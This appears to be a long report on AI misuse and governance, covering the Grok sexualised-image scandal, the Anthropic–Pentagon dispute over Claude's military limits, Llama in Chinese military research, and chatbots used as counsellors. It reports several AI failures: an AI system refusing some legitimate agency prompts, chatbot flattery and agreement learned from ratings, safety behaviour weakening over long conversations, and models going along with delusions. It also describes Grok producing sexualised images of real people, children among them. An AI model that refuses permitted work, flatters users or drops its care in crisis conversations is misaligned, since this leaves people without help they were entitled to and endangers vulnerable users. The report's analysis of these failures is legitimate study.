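Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that a developer can later tighten or revoke, provided it acts in good faith and treats all users alike. In their example, a developer releases software that analyses how people move, to prevent accidents at work, then learns that somebody is using it for mass surveillance. The developer bans that use and gives everyone 30 days to comply. This could work well against a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, such as an employer that bought the software for its warehouse. It would do much less against an anonymous nudifier, and Gagnon and colleagues accept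 that a notice would be unlikely to reach every downstream user. The first Stable Diffusion licence already reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but Stability AI had no way to do so on other people's machines.

### Grok, a system its provider could change

Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X, runs the chatbot Grok on its own servers. X users could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. The image feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress women and children rose sharply.

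In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65 per cent as sexualised images of men, women or children. Computer Weekly reported that a third study, by AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images it examined.

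These estimates cover more than non-consensual pornography, because the Center's definition included swimwear and some images may have shown consenting adults or invented people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 child abuse images, but that number is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the lower figure is appalling for 11 days. Not every sexualised image of a child necessarily meets the legal definition of abuse material.

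X first blamed its users, warning of consequences for anyone "prompting Grok to make illegal content" in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The people who typed the requests deserve blame, but xAI's software made the pictures and published them. The misuse was also very easy to foresee, because xAI's owner had just shown millions of followers what the feature could do.

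On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it said it would stop the Grok account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Each change applied to every user of the account, but neither stopped all the sexual images. Conger and colleagues found that after the changes the account mostly ignored requests to show women in bikinis but still put them in leotards, and that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. The Center found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January.

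Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. In Britain, Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service, as the Online Safety Act requires. Fines can reach £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's data protection regulator also began an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, and the European Commission is investigating under the EU's Digital Services Act.

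Ofcom has more power over the public part of the scandal, on X, than over private use of Grok. dig.watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, and X had left Grok's app and website unrestricted. In October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) adds that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. A provider that keeps control of its model can stop a harmful use within days, but only if it chooses to.

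### The case for open release

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. It argues that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect a model, test it and build their own safeguards. Researchers who study a closed model through its provider's interface often cannot see the probabilities behind an answer, which some safety tests require. People who run their own copy of a model also avoid unexpected updates. Several co-authors work for companies that release open models, including Meta and Mistral, but this does not weaken the point about research access.

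Open models also let smaller firms compete without renting a system from a rival, and they protect privacy. A hospital that runs a speech-to-text model on its own computers does not have to send recordings of patients to anyone else. A man making sexual images of a colleague gets the same privacy, and open weights cannot be released in a way that protects the hospital but not him.

Most people who adapt these generators are not making deepfakes. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, deepfake models made up 7.3 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants but 29 per cent of the Flux variants.

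François and colleagues also draw on an argument from computer security that publishing a tool attackers could use helps defenders more, since attackers often get such tools anyway. The argument works less well for sexual deepfakes. A company can study a hacking tool and repair the weakness it exploits, but downloading an image generator does not protect a woman from someone else's copy. Open generators may help researchers build detectors, but detection is of limited use when many of the pictures are already labeled as fake.

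### How much harm a release adds

A release adds only the harm that would not have happened without it. People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before Stable Diffusion, and closed services can be misused too. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, lists Grok and Meta AI among the services that users shared. Any developer releasing another open generator can point out that others are already available, but the new model may still add harm if it is much easier to use.

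The release of Flux is rough evidence that a new open image generator can add to deepfake misuse even when another is already available. Stable Diffusion had been free to download for two years when Flux came out, yet uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. By the end of 2024, the Flux deepfake models in the sample had about 722,000 downloads on Civitai, nearly as many as the 759,000 for the Stable Diffusion models, which had been available for much longer. Some of the people using Flux would otherwise have chosen Stable Diffusion, and nobody knows how many more images or victims resulted from Flux's release.

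Wang and colleagues, however, provide some evidence that much of the capacity for harm was in the base models before anyone adapted them. They gave the same kinds of harmful prompts to 170 adapted models and 18 base models, and an AI judge scored the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The adapted models averaged 3.42 on the content they advertised, while the base models averaged 3.07. The test covered many kinds of content, from gore to drug use, but did not measure how well a model reproduces a private person's face, which is what an adapter adds.

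The Grok case suggests that "it was already possible" is a weak defence for both open and closed systems. Nudifiers had existed for years before December 2025, but Grok's feature was easy to find and worked under any photo on the site, and the site's owner encouraged its use. The account's output rose fourteenfold in nine days. How easy a use is affects how many people attempt it, as it did when police forces began sharing cameras.

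Developers of open models can best address this misuse before release, when they can still remove sexual images from the training data, test what adapters can do, or decide not to publish the model. None of these is a complete safeguard, because further training can restore much of what a developer removed. Research and competition are strong general reasons for openness, but they don't justify releasing the weights of every photorealistic generator.

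### Laws on images, platforms and tools

The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, a requirement the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The Act does not forbid making an image of an adult in private or supplying the software to do so, so it mainly helps victims who know an image exists and can find it.

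British law also first targeted the sharing of sexual deepfakes, but since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. During the Grok scandal, ministers promised to outlaw nudification tools through the Crime and Policing Bill. In September Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. It had already fined one nudification service, but for weak age checks rather than for the images it produced.

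The EU has gone furthest in acting against the tools. Its ban on nudification apps applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News (*EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*). According to Jarovsky (*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

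On its face, this wording would not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok, since a bikini hides the body parts in question. It does cover general-purpose tools as well as purpose-built nudifiers. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market. xAI can meet that requirement on its own servers, but courts or regulators will have to decide what counts as adequate for a downloadable generator whose user can delete the safeguard.

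Enforcement against nudification sites has barely begun. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU. It may be easier to act against the sites' suppliers than against their operators. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, closed permanently in May 2025, blaming data loss and a critical service provider that had cut it off.

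## A commercial language model used in military operations

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its general-purpose language model, Claude, to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Unlike OpenAI with Whisper, Anthropic had sought the sensitive use, and it built a version of Claude for national security work. It wanted to refuse two uses but keep the department as a customer, whereas the company in the Mr. Deepfakes case cut its customer off. Anthropic and the department fell out over who decides which military uses are acceptable.

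### From Palantir's platform to the Maduro raid

The department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It got access through intermediaries, notably the data analytics firm Palantir, which announced a partnership with Anthropic that November. The fullest public account of the relationship is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on such intermediaries' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

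On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In February The Wall Street Journal and other outlets reported that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Nobody has disclosed what Claude did. It might have summarised documents weeks beforehand or helped to direct the raid, and these uses would raise very different questions. A source familiar with the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon said the company was confident the military had complied with its usage policy. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that the raid involved any misuse of Claude, or that Claude's output contributed to any harm.

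The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic questioned the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned it in a conversation with a software vendor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that press reports in the court record identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid, and that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never objected to particular military operations.

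Even if the executive did raise a concern, the record does not show whether it was about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Neither side claims that the operation broke the policy. Michael described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

### What a usage policy can do on a classified network

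Anthropic limits how people use the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave in line with human values, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and making customers agree to a usage policy. The real-time safeguards are mostly absent on a military system. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

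Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's technical role ends when it hands a model to the department or its main contractor. After that, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot send a small update, as it might with ordinary software. It has to train a replacement model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

Anthropic can refuse a use only in advance, by training a model to decline certain requests, refusing to sign a contract, or withholding the next version. The usage policy is a promise made by the firms that run the platforms. If the military broke the policy, Anthropic would first have to find out, and its complaint would probably be against a firm such as Palantir.

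Anthropic could find out how the military had used Claude from the contractor, a user or the press. If the executive who spoke to the contractor was checking this, the Pentagon treated one of the company's few ways of checking whether its policy was followed as a sign of bad faith. That reading is a guess, since the conversation is not public. The Pentagon's alarm is also understandable, because a supplier that asks about a secret operation may be thinking of withdrawing from the next one.

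The model cannot itself verify the purpose a user states, as a November 2026 study by Vals AI illustrates.

### Two limits and a deadline

By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for defence work already allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

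On 9 January the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the term "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

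Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

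### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

The older law, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description, because insisting openly on a contract term is not sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling also covered the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and noted that it could choose another supplier.

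The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority to review decisions under it. On 25 September a panel of that court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Under this law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. In the opinion Bot Mutiny describes, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that motive is irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

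Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording of the two laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagree about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning, which rests on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still gave it a large contract. The department acted against the company only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

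This timeline is good evidence that the refusal mattered, but the publicity may have mattered too. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin relied on that passage, which is more direct evidence of motive than the order of events. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. That is possible, but the government had already worked with the two limits in place for about two years, and no document from before the public quarrel mentions a supply chain risk.

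On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

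Other officials have treated Anthropic as a normal supplier. After the designation, the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying it.

### A model that stops in mid-operation

The appeals court's main practical worry was that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). This could happen in two ways, and the evidence for each is very different.

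In the first scenario, Anthropic interferes remotely. Michael warned in March that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle if it felt someone had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic responded with sworn statements that it cannot access a model on the department's systems. The government offered nothing to contradict them, and a week later Michael dropped the claim from his next declaration.

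In the second case, the constraint is already in the model when it arrives. Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version through training. The department will want new versions because, as the majority put it, it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Evidence that Anthropic has no remote switch does not address this concern. In a mild precedent from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, whose safeguards Anthropic had designed for the general public, so this looks like the portability trap. Nobody suggested malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

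Testing reduces the risk but may miss rare failures. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, at random. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no wrongful refusals, while an operation that sends the model 5,000 requests would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one. The department's testing is better than random testing because it uses the kinds of task the department has in mind, but it cannot cover every situation.

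A refusal matters more when no human is there to work around it. An analyst whose request fails can rephrase it, use another program or do the work by hand, but no one can do this for a weapon operating without a human. The court's concern is therefore most serious for autonomous weapons, one of the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude. In that case, it supports the company's limit as well as the Pentagon's complaint.

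The worry also applies to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. In the other case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than competing models. But Anthropic had said openly which uses it opposed, so the Pentagon could imagine it training that opposition into a future model. A company that held the same views but kept quiet would pose the same risk and avoid the label, so the ruling, if it stands, gives suppliers a reason not to disclose their objections.

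### Whether a maker may refuse

Anthropic's position combines two arguments, one for each limit. The argument about weapons is mainly about reliability:

1. Current language models make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users can reliably predict.
2. When a weapon acts without a human decision, nobody can catch a mistake before it kills someone.
3. The maker understands the model's failures well enough to judge that it is unfit for this use.
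4. A maker should not supply a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail with grave results.

The third premise is the most open to challenge. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowledge of "how these particular models behave", not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise in operations. But the Pentagon tests the models too, and it knows far more about weapons, including how often human soldiers make mistakes. Judging whether a model is good enough requires both kinds of knowledge. The argument also depends on the first premise, so if models became reliable enough, Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse.

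Its case against mass surveillance relies less on reliability. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but most of the argument is about the law:

1. Legislators wrote the rules on surveillance when watching everyone took more staff than any agency had.
2. AI removes that practical limit, so surveillance can be lawful and still destroy the privacy that people had under the same rules.
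3. A company need not help with something it believes to be wrong merely because the law allows it.

The spread of cheap licence-plate-reader searches supports the first two premises. Better models would strengthen this argument. But Anthropic is making a moral and political judgement here, and its engineers have no special authority on such matters.

Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that Anthropic could have relied on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples. Özden says the Pentagon was similarly demanding that Anthropic create new models that would carry out surveillance and run autonomous weapons. But a usage policy is only a contract, and Anthropic could delete a clause without creating a new model. Özden's argument works if Anthropic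 has trained Claude to resist those uses, but in that case the appeals court was right to worry about what training might make the model refuse.

### Whether a government may insist

The Pentagon's argument begins with who answers to the public:

1. Decisions about military force belong to officials whom voters can remove, directly or through the president.
2. Congress and the courts set the limits on those decisions.
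3. A supplier that adds limits of its own gains power over operations without answering to voters.
4. The armed forces cannot rely on a tool whose maker may object to how they use it.

It follows that a supplier should either accept every lawful use or not supply the armed forces at all.

Amodei accepted the first premise, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The second premise is weaker than it looks, because much military activity is secret and the executive branch usually decides for itself whether an operation is lawful. Courts and voters may therefore learn of a mistake years later or never. That is a reason for Congress to write clearer rules, but it does not obviously give a company the right to write them.

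Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends on the alternatives, and Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors who raised no such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal deprived the Pentagon of a product it liked but did not prevent any operation. The accusation would have more force if every leading laboratory refused the same use, because a few executives would then be setting defence policy.

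According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a military should not have to phone a supplier in the middle of an attack, so the Pentagon had good reason to reject the arrangement. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

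Even if all four premises are true, they justify buying from another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help with, but not forbidding defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order. A maker's right to refuse and a government's right to buy elsewhere are compatible. It is harder to decide what to do about contractors who use Claude inside products they sell to the military. The appeals court allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining each use. That is simpler to administer, but it excludes uses that neither of Anthropic's limits would affect.

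### What other laboratories agreed to

xAI quickly agreed to supply Grok without restrictions, according to Lawfare. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the day after Hegseth announced the designation. It claimed three limits, the two that Anthropic had insisted on and a ban on high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract wording that OpenAI published was looser. It restricts autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Lawfare points out that Hegseth can rewrite department policy. On surveillance, it rules out only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, which seems to allow monitoring with some constraints. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, but the published wording supports part of the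 criticism, because a limit that applies only where existing rules already require it adds little to "all lawful uses".

Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court, in their personal capacities. But because their employers are willing to supply the Pentagon, one company's refusal may change which model the military uses more than what it does with AI.

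### Llama in Chinese military research

Meta had faced a much simpler breach of its terms two years earlier, and could do even less about it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model. Their version, ChatBIT, was meant for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. It had been further trained on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The researchers did not say in their paper whether anyone had put it into service, so ChatBIT is evidence of interest more than of a working military system.

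Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also said that a single outdated version of Llama mattered little given how much China was spending on AI. Meta may well have been right about that, but its reply implies that the prohibition had no practical effect, since the researchers already had the weights and Meta could not recall them.

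Anthropic cannot see how its model is used on a classified network any more than Meta could see how its model was used in Beijing. Unlike Meta, however, Anthropic knows who has its model and has a contract it can cite. It can also withhold the next version from a single customer, whereas Meta could keep a new open model from the Academy only by not releasing it to anyone.

Within days of the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work. The company had decided to oppose its use by some armed forces rather than all military use.

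## General chatbots used as counsellors and companions

Companies offer general chatbots such as Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as assistants for almost any task. Many people use them for mental health or emotional support, though, as *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) points out, developers did not originally design the underlying models for this. The Pentagon spent months negotiating over what it could do with Claude, but anyone can use it as a counsellor without negotiating with its provider. There is no intermediary such as a hospital or police force, so the person who chooses the new purpose is usually also the person harmed.

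The purpose can also change within a single conversation, whereas function creep in a police force can take years. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) notes that long coaching or counselling sessions occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had come for something else.

### One adult in ten, two messages in a hundred

For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer said they used them for companionship. About half of adults never use a chatbot, so roughly one in five chatbot users uses one for emotional support. The share is also one in five among all adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Among teenagers it is 12 per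 cent, according to a separate survey reported by Silberling (2026) in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*.

Figures from chat logs are much lower. In a study of ChatGPT messages, summarised in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent involved games and role-play. Anthropic used an automated analysis to class 2.9 per cent of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as "affective", its term for personal exchanges that meet an emotional or psychological need. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of the conversations.

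Most of the gap probably arises because one method counts people and the other counts conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and only 20 of them discuss their troubles, in five conversations each. A survey would find that 20 per cent of these people use the chatbot for support. A count of the 5,000 conversations would find 100 about personal troubles, which is 2 per cent.

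Estimates of use also depend on definitions. Anthropic excluded creative writing and short role-plays from its count. A later analysis of a million Claude conversations, described by the University of Michigan, found that about 6 per cent sought personal advice, but this included advice on careers and money. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that 16 per cent of American adults had asked AI for mental health information in the past year, though some may only have looked up a drug's side effects.

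People's descriptions of their own use also differ from what their chats show. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters, and found that 11.8 per cent named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Among those who shared their chat histories, 92.9 per cent had had at least one companionship conversation. They volunteered their chats, and the site invites role-play, so the second figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT use. Still, asking people only about their main use of any chatbot will miss a lot of occasional use.

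The most quoted figure on this use of chatbots may also be the least reliable. Refinery29's *AI Therapy Is Helping Our Wallets, But Is It Helping Our Minds?* cites a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* ranking that put therapy and companionship first among uses of AI. The ranking drew on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that fixed a spreadsheet formula.

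At 2.5 billion messages a day, a share of 1.9 per cent comes to more than 47 million. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. The harm is therefore likely to fall on people far from the average, so a low average is not very reassuring.

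### Why training favours agreement

Developers shape a chatbot's manner partly through ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly. Many people like being agreed with, so agreeable answers score well. Chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree is called sycophancy.

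A mild preference among the raters can produce a strong tendency in the model. If raters choose the agreeable answer over the candid one six times in ten, the odds are 1.5 to 1. In the standard form of this training, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In theory, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1, the odds increase about 58-fold, and a model that agreed half the time before training would agree about 98 per cent of the time afterwards. Real training also rewards accuracy and safety, which can counteract this effect.

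In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users too much. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

A chatbot that agrees with everything can do far more damage as a counsellor than when it comments on a school essay. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, reviewed ten clinical guides and manuals from Britain and the United States. According to this guidance, therapists should challenge a client's thinking where appropriate and not go along with delusions. Anthropic found that Claude resisted something the user said or asked for less than 10 per cent of the time in supportive conversations. That rate may be right for advice about a job interview,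 but the average doesn't show whether Claude pushed back when it mattered.

### Long conversations with nobody else present

Each time a chatbot replies, its model processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Safety training strongly influences the reply in a short exchange, but after hundreds of messages the conversation's tone and assumptions can outweigh it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might give a crisis line's number when a user first mentions suicide, but much later give an answer that breaks its own rules. Protection is therefore weakest for the people who write the most, including many of those who depend most on the chatbot.

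A therapist might see a client for an hour a week, while a chatbot is available at any hour. That is an advantage in a country where, as Moore and colleagues note, only 48 per cent of people who need mental health care get it. But when a conversation never has to end, it also loses the breaks in which someone might sleep or ring a friend.

Usually no professional is involved in these conversations. A therapist can lose their licence for misconduct and can arrange a hospital admission. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it sent conversations to human reviewers when a user planned to harm other people, and that the reviewers might contact the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. This is defensible, since people might stop confiding in a chatbot if doing so could bring the police to their home. But it also meant that a user could be in obvious danger without any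 person finding out.

### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users are in serious trouble. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 400 million in early 2025, and the number has grown since. With 400 million users, 0.15 per cent is 600,000 people a week.

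These estimates could be well off in either direction. When few users are at risk, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the total. If 1,500 users in a million are at risk, a detector that finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would count about 2,200, nearly 50 per cent too many. A stricter detector would miss more people and could give a total that is too low. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly.

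The estimates show that by October 2025 OpenAI knew that many people with signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis were talking to ChatGPT every week. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal or psychotic, and measuring the chatbot's effect would require comparing its users with similar people who do not use it.

### Chatbots against therapists

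Moore and colleagues also tested how language models respond to serious symptoms. They wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, among them suicidal thoughts, delusions and mania. They gave several models these messages and instructions that summarised good clinical practice, sometimes placing an extract from a real therapy transcript before the message. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80 per cent of the time.

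The models handled mania well and responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to delusions only about 45 per cent of the time. When one message came from someone who claimed to be dead, every model invited the person to say more, and none told them they were alive.

The test was small, with only ten messages and no patients, and the models are now old. However, the added instructions greatly improved the results, and an ordinary user would not have known to supply them.

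OpenAI's own tests suggest that its models improved during 2025, though the size of the improvement varies with who or what graded the answers. On a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, an automated test rated 92 per cent of the updated GPT-5's answers as compliant, up from 27 per cent for the version released that August. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the update with GPT-4o found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers, depending on the topic, so around half of the bad answers remained. The two results do not conflict, because they compare the update with different older models. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so ordinary ones go wrong much less often. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which limits the precision of any such score.

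### Products built for therapy

A therapy label does not make a chatbot safer. Moore and colleagues sent their ten messages to five commercial bots, most of them presented as therapists, which responded appropriately only about half the time. The lowest score, around 40 per cent, went to Noni, a bot on the therapy platform 7 Cups. On Character.AI, a bot called "Licensed CBT Therapist" had accumulated nearly 20 million chats. (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, and software cannot hold a licence to practise it.)

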